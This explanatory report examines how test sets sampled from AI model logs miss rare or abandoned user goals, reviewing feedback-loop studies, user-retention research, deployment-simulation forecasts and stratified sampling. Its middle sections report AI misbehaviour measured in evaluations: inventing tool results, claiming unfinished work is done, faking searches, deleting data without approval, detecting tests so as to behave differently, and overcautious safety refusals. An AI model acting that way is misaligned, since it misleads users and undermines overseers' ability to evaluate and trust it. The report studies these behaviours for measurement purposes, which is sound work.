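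Their simulation has two groups of artificial data points, each with 1,000 new arrivals per round. A simple classifier labels the points and is retrained each round to minimise its average error over the users who remain. One setting of the classifier serves both groups well, but the best setting for either group alone does no better than chance on the other. At the start, accuracy is high and about equal for the two groups. Random variation then leaves one group slightly smaller, and retraining shifts the classifier towards the larger one. On most runs, the smaller group's accuracy falls quickly after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, that group supplies almost no data.

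#### Why a fair balance can be unstable

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a balance between equally large, equally well-served groups can be unstable under retraining, meaning that a small disturbance grows instead of dying out. The balance is unstable if improving the model for one group harms another enough, relative to how strongly users react to errors.

Their simplest example has two groups of users and a model that must give everyone the same number. One group wants −1 and the other wants +1, and each user's error is the squared distance from the number they want. With equal groups, the best average answer is 0, which gives everyone an error of 1. Retention is e^(−error), so about 37% of each group stays. For the balance to be stable, a measure of the conflict between the groups must be no more than

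number of groups × (1 − retention) / (fall in retention per unit of extra error)

Here that limit is 2 × 0.63 / 0.37, or about 3.4, and the conflict measures 4, so the balance is unstable.

If the +1 group becomes slightly larger by chance, retraining moves the answer towards +1. That group's error falls and the other group's rises, so by the formula the difference in their sizes grows by about 10% in the next round. If developers instead left the model at 0, both groups would keep 37% of their users and gain the same number of newcomers, so the difference would shrink by 63%.

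#### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea with people. They trained simple word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share written in African-American English from 10% to 90%. For each mix, they trained one model to minimise average error and another with distributionally robust optimisation, which gives extra weight to the examples with the highest error. Then 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets with help from one of the ten models. Half the workers got tweets in African-American English and half in standard American English.

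Afterwards the workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers put these answers into the retention formula and simulated many rounds. For African-American English, the robust method raised the median rating from 3.7 to 4.0 and estimated retention from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell only slightly for the other group.

The experiment supports the claim that worse predictions make people less willing to continue, but no participants left, so it does not show a group shrinking. A worker's answer about a system they had used for ten tweets is also a weak guide to what they would do with a product they relied on. According to the paper, running the whole process with real users would have been too expensive.

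#### How far this carries over to AI assistants

These results concern retraining. They do not show that choosing test cases from logs has the same effect, because a test set changes what developers notice rather than changing the model directly. Even for training, the simulation is an extreme case. Its classifier can serve one group better only by serving the other worse, whereas a large language model can often improve at one goal without getting worse at another. Developers also train assistants on much besides user logs.

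General progress in models can also break the loop that runs through testing. Newer models failed much less often on the old requests that Potts and Sudhof reran, and this improvement didn't require anyone to notice each failure. The loop should matter most for failures that general improvements don't fix, such as those caused by a missing tool or an overcautious safety rule.

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that overall accuracy can improve while a badly served group disappears, because the shrinking group counts for less in the average. They group the Hashimoto model with studies of similar feedback loops in predictive policing, lending and recommender systems. Predictive policing software sends patrols to places with many recorded crimes, and the patrols record more crimes there, which are fed back into the software.

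Hashimoto and colleagues cite research that observed such loops in policing and credit markets, but most of the papers that Creager and colleagues review model loops instead of measuring them. The comparison with policing is also loose, because policing software directly influences where new records come from, while an assistant affects its log only through its users' decisions. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how people react to failures.

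### Whether people stop asking after a failure

The most relevant evidence on individual tasks comes from voice assistants. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 199 examples of failures and used interviews and surveys to study how people responded. People often stopped using the assistant for the task that had failed, but soon returned to similar use. This supports the first step of the loop but suggests that the effect is temporary.

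Even a temporary pause after a failure distorts the log. Suppose two goals have equal demand, and people normally attempt each one daily but skip three days after a failure. They attempt a goal with a 5% failure rate every 1.15 days on average, and a goal with a 50% failure rate every 2.5 days. The goal that fails more often then accounts for about 32% of the logged requests instead of 50%. This distortion is milder than the 9% share in the table, and it would end soon after a repair because people keep trying.

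For chatbots, some of the evidence is anecdotal. Besides the participant in *MonitrLLM* who retreated to simple tasks, another stopped a long coding session because "it was too much work to continue troubleshooting". These were two of 26 students in a two-week pilot, and the students chose which conversations to report. The pilot also found an effect in the opposite direction. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages and successful ones averaged 3.1, so a test set sampled by message would overrepresent failed conversations. Sampling whole conversations, or only their opening messages as K-Dense does, avoids this.

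#### Persistence within a conversation

Most people do not give up at once after a failure. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, found that users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction and restarted within the same thread in only 0.8%. Attempts at repair led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time. Rewording a request after the system had removed an image worked less well, with an unproductive outcome in 40.4% of cases.

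The study can show that users who stay in the chat usually keep trying, but not how many leave, because it did not capture those who left. It also does not follow users into later weeks, when someone who spent an hour repairing an answer may decide not to ask for that kind of help again.

#### Moving to another product

In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), several participants said they restarted the conversation or changed models when their attempts to fix a response failed. One said, "I hop around because one of them will probably solve it". When users switch to a competitor's model, their next attempt at the same goal appears in the competitor's log.

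*State of AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Some early users of a new model stay with it even after newer models arrive, because it was the first to do their work well enough. Users who do not find such a model keep switching. This suggests that a company may see few requests for a goal until its model becomes good at it. But people also switch because of price or speed, so retention alone cannot show how much of the switching is due to failures.

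#### Signs in both directions

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of failures over time. The researchers collected the full ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, containing 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They sorted the messages into 42 types and tested which types predicted how much a student used ChatGPT the following week. Students used ChatGPT less after weeks in which they often had to rephrase their prompts, expressed frustration or received inconsistent answers, and more after weeks in which it often apologised and corrected itself. The researchers conclude that whether the problem was resolved mattered more than whether an error occurred.

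In the analysis of how long students kept using ChatGPT overall, the association went the other way. Students who received more inconsistent answers used it for longer. This result is hard to trust as evidence that errors did not drive students away. The analysis counted the end of each donated history as the end of use, even though a student might have opened ChatGPT again the next day. It also used 23 predictors for only 36 students, and those who used ChatGPT for longer had more time to encounter errors. The weekly result is somewhat more useful for judging the loop, although a heavy week of assignments could affect both the number of problems and later use.

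In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) report evidence that failures don't put people off. They showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users of AI agents, who said whether each one had happened to them and how willing they would be to delegate again. People who had experienced a failure were about 0.9 points more willing on a five-point scale, and considered the failure less serious, than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it.

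One explanation is that people learn to manage failures. Participants who had experienced a failure often described giving clearer instructions or checking the work more carefully. But the study deliberately recruited frequent users, so it probably missed people who gave up on agents after a bad failure. The result shows that many people keep using agents after failures, but not what fraction do.

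### Whether users' requests narrow over time

If failures teach people what not to ask, individual users should ask for fewer kinds of things over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested for such changes in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the study that also counted WildChat's repeated templates. They followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024, excluding anyone who had used it in the previous three months. A model sorted each of the 812,650 conversations by subject and by purpose, such as looking up a fact or generating text.

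The number of distinct purposes and subjects fell by roughly 10–30% between the first and last quarter of each user's active days. The decline appeared among light, moderate and heavy users. Users changed little in most other ways. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%.

The loop would produce this narrowing, but the study did not test whether failures caused it. People may try many things in their first weeks out of curiosity and then keep only the uses they like, even if everything they tried worked. The study's nine purpose categories are also too broad to show what happened to rare goals. Someone who stopped asking about local tax rules but still asked about film times would count as having the same purpose throughout.

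#### The effect of new users

The mix of requests across all Copilot users changed much more than individual habits did. Simple lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that new users with different habits drove these changes. In the retention formula, this is a change in arrivals.

Most Copilot users were active on only a few days, which weakens the case for a strong loop in which failures lead users to stop asking for certain things. Each wave of newcomers can bring back goals that earlier users abandoned. Heavy users, however, supply far more conversations per person, so a sample of conversations gives them more weight than a sample of people would. They also completed more of their tasks from the beginning, as one would expect if people who succeed are more likely to stay.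 The completion labels are poor evidence for this, since two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a test sample, and the model often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no concrete task.

A goal could also stay rare in the log after the model's failure on it has been fixed. If people seldom reconsider what they use an assistant for, a user who dropped a goal last year may not discover that a newer model can handle it.

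#### The contrary evidence from WildChat

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and found that its light and moderate users explored more over time, while heavy users showed no significant change. The table compares the two collections.

| | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct purposes and subjects per user over time | Fell in every activity group | Rose for light and moderate users, no significant change for heavy users |
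| How the study identified users | Account logins and cookies | Scrambled internet addresses |
| Programming, among light users | 5.1% of conversations | 14.5% |
| Creative writing, among light users | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel, among light users | 3.2% | 0.6% |

The rise in WildChat counts against any claim that users generally narrow their requests, though it may partly reflect how the study identified people. Members of a household can share an internet address, so if a second person starts using the chatbot, the records look like one person making a wider range of requests. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that looked like large shared networks, but that filter would miss many households.

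WildChat's users are also unusual because they reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a platform popular with programmers and AI researchers. Even its light users make requests similar to those of Copilot's heaviest users. People who enjoy experimenting with models may well explore more over time, while people who want a quick answer settle into a routine. Neither collection represents all users, so a developer whose product attracts office workers can't assume that WildChat shows how those workers behave.

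#### New requests in familiar wording

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 7,955 WildChat users and separated what the users asked for from how they phrased it. After about five sessions, users had typically settled on two to four ways of wording a request, and they rarely added more.

Long-term users kept making new kinds of request. The average number of kinds they had tried rose by about 0.65 per session, with no sign of slowing, which counts against the idea that people soon learn a fixed list of things an assistant can do. But this running total still includes kinds of request that users have given up, so it cannot show whether they stopped asking for things that had failed. It also covers only people who used the site over at least 15 days, which leaves out those who quit early.

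Users who varied their wording more in their first few sessions also kept using the site longer. Zhu and colleagues cannot say whether the variety caused them to stay. Trying different wordings may have helped users find ones that worked, or people who are more interested in chatbots may both experiment more and stay longer.

### How users adapt their wording to a model

People can also respond to a failure by keeping the goal and changing the request. Some participants in *Feedback by Design* broke large tasks into smaller ones and guided the model through each step. The goal then remains in the log, but perhaps as four short coding requests instead of one long one. A test set built from those requests tests a new model on the pieces but not on the whole task.

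*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* measures how much the wording of people's prompts depends on the model they use. Across two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned 3,750 people to the image generator DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote their prompts. In one experiment, people tried to copy a target image as closely as possible, and in the other they designed a logo. Each person wrote at least ten prompts without knowing which model they had.

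People copied images more accurately with DALL-E 3 than with DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got about half of the total improvement. The other half came from the prompts people wrote while using DALL-E 3. These were 24% longer on average and gave no clear benefit when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2. In the logo experiment, different prompts accounted for only about 7% of the improvement.

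A test set taken from an old log therefore contains wording that people chose for an old model. For tasks with an exact target, it may underestimate how well people will do with a new model once they have adjusted. The logo result suggests that this error can be small for open-ended work. However, both experiments used image generators. Each participant also used only one model, so the results do not show how quickly existing users change their habits after an upgrade.

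Zhu and colleagues found 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when it became available. Before the move, these users had come to phrase their requests in much the same way each time, but their wording changed markedly afterward. Habits can therefore loosen when people know they are using a new model. However, these users had chosen to try GPT-4, and the comparison covered their wording, so it remains unclear whether people also return to goals they had given up on.

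### Measuring the whole loop

No published study appears to have measured the whole loop in an AI assistant. Such a study would track whether users who encounter failures on a goal later ask for it less, whether the goal's share of the logs falls, whether the next test set includes fewer cases of it, and whether developers are slower to fix it. Under proportional sampling, a smaller share of the logs leads to fewer test cases, so that step needs no experiment. The least studied steps are how failures change later requests for the same goal and how test results change developers' priorities.

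The tianpan.co post suggests grouping users by the first thing they asked for and comparing how many in each group are still active in their third month. Developers could do this with ordinary account records, but the comparison would be misleading by itself. Someone who asks for a wedding speech may never need another, however good it was, while a programmer has a reason to return every day.

A fairer comparison would hold the goal constant. A company releasing a new model can give it to a random half of its users and leave the rest with the old one. If the new model handles a particular goal much better, the company can compare how often users of each model ask for that goal again after their first attempt. The difference would estimate how much failures reduce later requests. For a goal at 0.02% of traffic, the company would need a very large log, since 100,000 conversations would include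 only about ten cases for each model.

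## What replaying logged conversations predicts, and what it misses

The strongest argument for sampling from logs is that it produces forecasts developers can check. If old requests resemble new ones, a new model should fail on logged requests about as often as after release. Williams and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5 series with a method they call deployment simulation, in which a new model answers requests that users sent to an older one.

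### How deployment simulation works

1. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers have not yet listed.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix the grading instructions. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, then labels every reply. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast for it.
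5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers sample individual messages, so a long conversation is more likely to be selected than a short one. The old model generated the earlier replies in each conversation, so the new model continues a conversation that might have gone differently with its own replies. The researchers replay only one reply because simulating several did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

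The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The exclusions described earlier, such as business accounts and conversations with attached files, applied to both the replayed conversations and the real traffic after release, so the forecasts were not tested on the excluded traffic.

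The list had 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. All were uncommon in GPT-5.4's real traffic, with rates from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

### Comparison with difficult prompts

OpenAI already had a test set for disallowed content drawn from production. In the system card for GPT-5.4 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI explains that it built the set around requests that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. Developers might still hope that a model that does worse on these hard cases will also do worse in ordinary use.

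Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content across three model releases, using each method to make 27 predictions of whether a rate would rise or fall. Replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those with no difficult prompts, replay was right for 84% of changes of that size.

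Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concern extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so the score stayed at zero while the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000. A set of old failures can't show that a risk is rising once every model passes it. Without extremism, replay predicts the direction correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller lead. Replay's correct predictions on extremism also depend on very few replies. If each simulation had about 200,000 conversations, as the sample sizes suggest, the forecasts correspond to one to three extremist replies per model, and a difference of one reply decided the predicted direction.

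A hand-picked set can also mislead because of the prompts it contains. When GPT-5.5 scored worse on the prompts about hate, OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation.

Replay also estimated GPT-5.4's actual rates better than difficult prompts did for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content. The difference was barely significant, and Williams and colleagues do not count it as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved those estimates and raised p from 0.006 to 0.047.

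### Comparison with assuming no change

A developer can also forecast without replaying conversations, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. They revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Their main hypothesis was that replay would predict more accurately than the assumption of no change, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and less accurate for the other 9.

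Replay's predictions were closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and looking only at the ones that did puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage.

The table shows how uneven the forecasts were.

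| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay detected the threefold rise in false claims about tools, which assuming no change would have missed. It failed on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay forecast a fall in calculator hacking, but the rate rose, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given a forecast about three times too low.

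In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the correlation between predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts for three models was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. This figure makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for assuming no change. The size of the errors is more informative, with the median forecast off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by a factor of roughly 10 or more.

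### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users' requests have changed or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own log with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the simulation or from chance, since the model and the mix of requests are the same. The gap between GPT-5.4's replays of its own log and of GPT-5.2's log shows the effect of different requests.

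The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since fixed this mismatch. But in the later system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own log still gave a median error of 1.5, with some gaps too large to be noise. OpenAI had also changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

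Requests change over time, even without a new model. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to get broader coverage, but they now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

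#### Replaying agents' work

Simulation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding session can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a second model simulate the results of each command. They then gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

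OpenAI has some evidence that these replays predict real behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed internal coding work, and the results indicated that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use.

The replays cover only sessions where the researchers could recover the state of the code. This further narrows the sampling frame and may exclude rare goals more often than common ones, because a task that depends on an unusual external system is probably harder to reconstruct than an ordinary bug fix.

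### How rare a failure the method can find

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculate that they would probably have found any kind that occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, 700,000 conversations contain 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than 10 is 0.5%. If there are at most 10 new kinds this common, the chance that any of them appears fewer than 10 times is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%.

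The calculation assumes that the audit detects every new kind of misbehaviour with at least 10 cases. The evidence for this is one success in hindsight. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it by replaying older conversations before the release. This is encouraging because it shows that old requests can expose a failure that the old model never had. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, and we can infer little from a single case about how often the audit misses subtler misbehaviour.

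OpenAI's pre-release simulations were smaller, with 200,000 conversations, so the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages for misbehaviour that is already on the list, because even a few cases of it are useful. It recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer, including the 1-in-10-million failures for which Williams and colleagues propose skewed sampling. Their results come from successive versions of a similar product, and they warn against expecting the same accuracy after a sudden change in what models can do, because old requests may not bring out the new abilities.

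### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Replayed conversations can be hard for a model to distinguish from real use, which is an advantage regardless of how accurate replay's forecasts are. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional evaluations, but it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, so it could barely distinguish the two.

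Williams and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning. In real traffic, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment in 0.018% of cases, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment evaluations. Its reasoning discussed how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real cases, compared with 62% to 76% in the same evaluations. On all of these measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

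The advantage looks smaller for a newer model doing agentic work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced those original sessions, so part of the gap may reflect how readily Astra brings up tests in any setting. Astra's rate was still far higher in scenarios written to provoke deception or sabotage, where Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, measured 41.1% at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

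In the replayed tasks, Astra received 34 flags for seriously unwanted actions, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Excluding every task in which either model expressed awareness of a test widens the gap to about 57%, so expressed awareness does not explain Astra's better result. The models may also detect a test without mentioning it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol's outputs mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5's did, and that the system card warned against taking this as reassurance.

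### Replaying a public log

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot use its logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users and uses differ from those of many other products. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

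*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this work to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly its real rate, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

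The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, such as promising to continue a task in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. The exact multiple is doubtful because they also report an average error of only 3.6 across eight kinds that include these six. The 37 comes from raw error ratios, which can become enormous when a sample contains very few cases. A statistical test that allows for small counts also found significantly larger errors on the six, so the evidence that the errors are larger is stronger than the evidence for the exact multiple.

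The likely reason is that WildChat contains little agentic work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An old log can support good forecasts of failures in ordinary chat even if it supports poor forecasts of failures that depend on requests it lacks.

#### Agreement with a synthetic test

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour in the replies. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The 11 models in both rankings appeared in almost identical order, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and 53 of 55 pairs in the same order.

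This is surprising, since WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests and Petri tests for dangerous behaviour in contrived situations. One possibility is that models that behave well in ordinary chat also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as made-up facts and excessive compliance determine much of Petri's overall score too. They do not know which is right. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out the bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

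Neither reading implies that tests on everyday prompts can replace tests on unusual ones. Two models can rank in the same order on both tests and still fail on different goals, because an overall score averages over goals.

### What accurate forecasts show about rare goals

Deployment simulation predicts the rates of misbehaviours, each of which can occur with thousands of different goals. In the 520-goal example, a bad goal produces 16 failures per 100,000 conversations. Suppose all 16 are false claims that work is finished, which GPT-5.4 made 259 times per 100,000 replies. If the goal were missing from the log, the forecast would fall by about 6%. That drop would be too small to notice, because the median forecast is off by a factor of 1.5.

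Most failures on a rare goal would not count towards any of the 20 rates. The category for fabricated facts covers only statements that the model's own reasoning marks as untrue. A wrong answer about a local housing rule is not counted if the model's reasoning treats it as correct, even though it does the same harm to a tenant who relies on it. The audit for new problems has the same limit because it looks for misaligned behaviour, not for subjects on which the model is often wrong.

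People used WildChat in 2023 and 2024 for different things than they used ChatGPT for in 2026, yet forecasts based on WildChat were often within a factor of three of the actual rates of misbehaviour. If logs with different user goals can give similar rates, then similar rates are weak evidence that a log covers the goals users have now.

None of this is a fault in replay itself, and its scale could help a great deal with rare goals. A test set of 1,000 requests has a 15% chance of containing a failure on a given bad goal. A replay of 200,000 conversations, with goals in the same proportions, would contain about 40 conversations for each rare goal. The model would fail in about 32 of the 40 if the goal is a bad one and in about 2 if the goal mostly works, a difference too large to put down to chance. To see it, developers would have to sort the conversations by goal and grade whether each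 reply did what the user wanted. OpenAI notes that the method could in principle measure any property of a model's behaviour. Grading is the hard part, because a grading model may be least reliable on the unusual subjects where the new model goes wrong.

A larger replay would still miss goals that users have given up on. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against later traffic from the same product, and a goal that users had abandoned before the first log would be missing from both the replayed conversations and the later traffic. Their error analysis has the same limitation. They found that changes in requests mattered less than flaws in the simulation, but they compared requests sent to GPT-5.2 with those sent to GPT-5.4, and neither set includes what people had already stopped asking for.

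In the earlier model of dissatisfied users, the logged failure rate settles at 9.1%, although it would be 27.5% if the two goals counted equally. Replaying that log with a new model that behaves the same way would forecast a failure rate of 9.1%, which would exactly match the rate in traffic after release.

If the new model instead halved the failure rate on the worse goal, a check soon after release would again match the forecast. The overall failure rate would rise only later, as more people with that goal stayed. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates between 7 and 21 days after its release, which is probably too soon for many people to have discovered that the model can now do something they had stopped asking for.

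## Sampling rare goals and likely failures more heavily

Developers sampling a log can give requests with rare goals, or requests that look likely to fail, a higher chance of selection than proportional sampling would. Because the developers set these chances, they know them exactly and can correct for them when calculating the overall failure rate.

### Stratified sampling and weights

In stratified sampling, developers divide the log into non-overlapping groups called strata. They decide how many requests to test from each stratum and draw that many at random from it. A stratum can be a single goal or a group of goals. If stratum h contains Nₕ of the log's N requests, and the assistant fails on a fraction fₕ of the nₕ requests tested from it, the estimated overall failure rate is

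R = (N₁/N)f₁ + (N₂/N)f₂ + … + (Nₖ/N)fₖ

This is the failure-rate identity with measured failure rates in place of the true ones. Each tested request has a sampling weight of Nₕ/nₕ, the number of requests in the log that it represents. The general version of this calculation, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each result by the request's probability of selection.

Suppose the developers in the 520-goal example test 25 requests from each common goal and one from each rare goal, or 1,000 in total. The log has 100,000 conversations, so each tested request represents an average of 180 conversations if its goal is common and 20 if its goal is rare. The developers should see about 10 failures on common goals and 62.5 on rare ones. Weighting each failure by the number of conversations it represents gives 10 × 180 + 62.5 × 20 = 3,050 failures in the log, which is the correct rate of 3.05%. Without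 the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 7.25%.

*Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026) tests a shopping site's search engine on 1,439 of the most frequent queries, 21,185 moderately frequent ones and 7,679 rare ones. The overall scores are unweighted averages, so they mostly reflect the moderately frequent queries, which make up 70% of the set, and don't describe performance on average traffic. The paper also reports a separate score for rare queries, which is more useful for checking whether the engine handles them well.

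### One test for every rare goal

In the example, each of the 50 bad goals gets one test, which has an 80% chance of failing. About 40 of the goals therefore produce a failing test, compared with 7 in a proportional sample of the same size. A proportional sample would need about 10,000 requests to reach 40.

The estimate of the overall rate is almost as precise as before. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate, rises only from 0.54 to 0.57 percentage points. To get the standard error, one adds up the following for every stratum and takes the square root of the total:

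(Nₕ/N)² × fₕ(1 − fₕ) / nₕ

A single test is a very rough measure of one goal's failure rate. But each rare goal adds little to the variance of the overall estimate, because its share of 0.0002 is squared. Estimates for the common goals become less precise, because they get 500 tests instead of about 900, but the estimate for the rare goals as a group becomes more precise, which makes up for most of this loss. The new design is as precise as a proportional sample of about 900 requests, so finding 33 more bad goals means losing the precision that about 100 tests would add.

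One failure does not prove that a goal is bad, since about 22 of the 450 mostly working goals will also fail their only test. The developers can test three more requests for each rare goal that failed, which takes about 190 tests. If they flag every goal that fails at least two of these three, they will flag about 36 of the 50 bad goals and will almost never flag a goal that mostly works.

The weights correct only for the developers' own sampling choices, so the result still underrepresents goals that users have abandoned. The design also requires more tests as the number of goals grows. Testing each work task in Anthropic's data just once would take more than 3,000 tests.

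### Neyman allocation

Statisticians have a formula for dividing a fixed number of tests among strata so that the overall average is as precise as possible. Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman, makes the number of tests proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation:

nₕ ∝ Nₕσₕ

The standard deviation σₕ measures how much results vary within the stratum. For tests that either pass or fail, it is √(fₕ(1 − fₕ)). If every request in a stratum passes, one test is enough to learn its failure rate, but you learn little from one test if half of them fail.

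Suppose the developers do not yet know which rare goals have high failure rates, so they put all 500 in one stratum. The stratum's failure rate is 12.5% and its standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.14 for the common goals. Neyman allocation therefore samples requests for rare goals 2.4 times as densely as requests for common ones. But the log contains nine times as many requests for common goals as for rare ones, so the rare goals get only 208 of the 1,000 tests, or about 0.4 per goal.

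| Design | Tests on common goals | Tests on rare goals | Bad goals with a failing test | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional sample | about 900 | about 100 | 7 | 0.54 |
| Neyman allocation with two strata | 792 | 208 | 14 | 0.50 |
| One test for each rare goal | 500 | 500 | 40 | 0.57 |

Even if the developers knew every goal's failure rate, the formula would assign only about half a test to each bad goal and about 42 to each common goal. The standard deviation of pass-or-fail results is at most 0.5, so it cannot offset a traffic share that is hundreds of times smaller.

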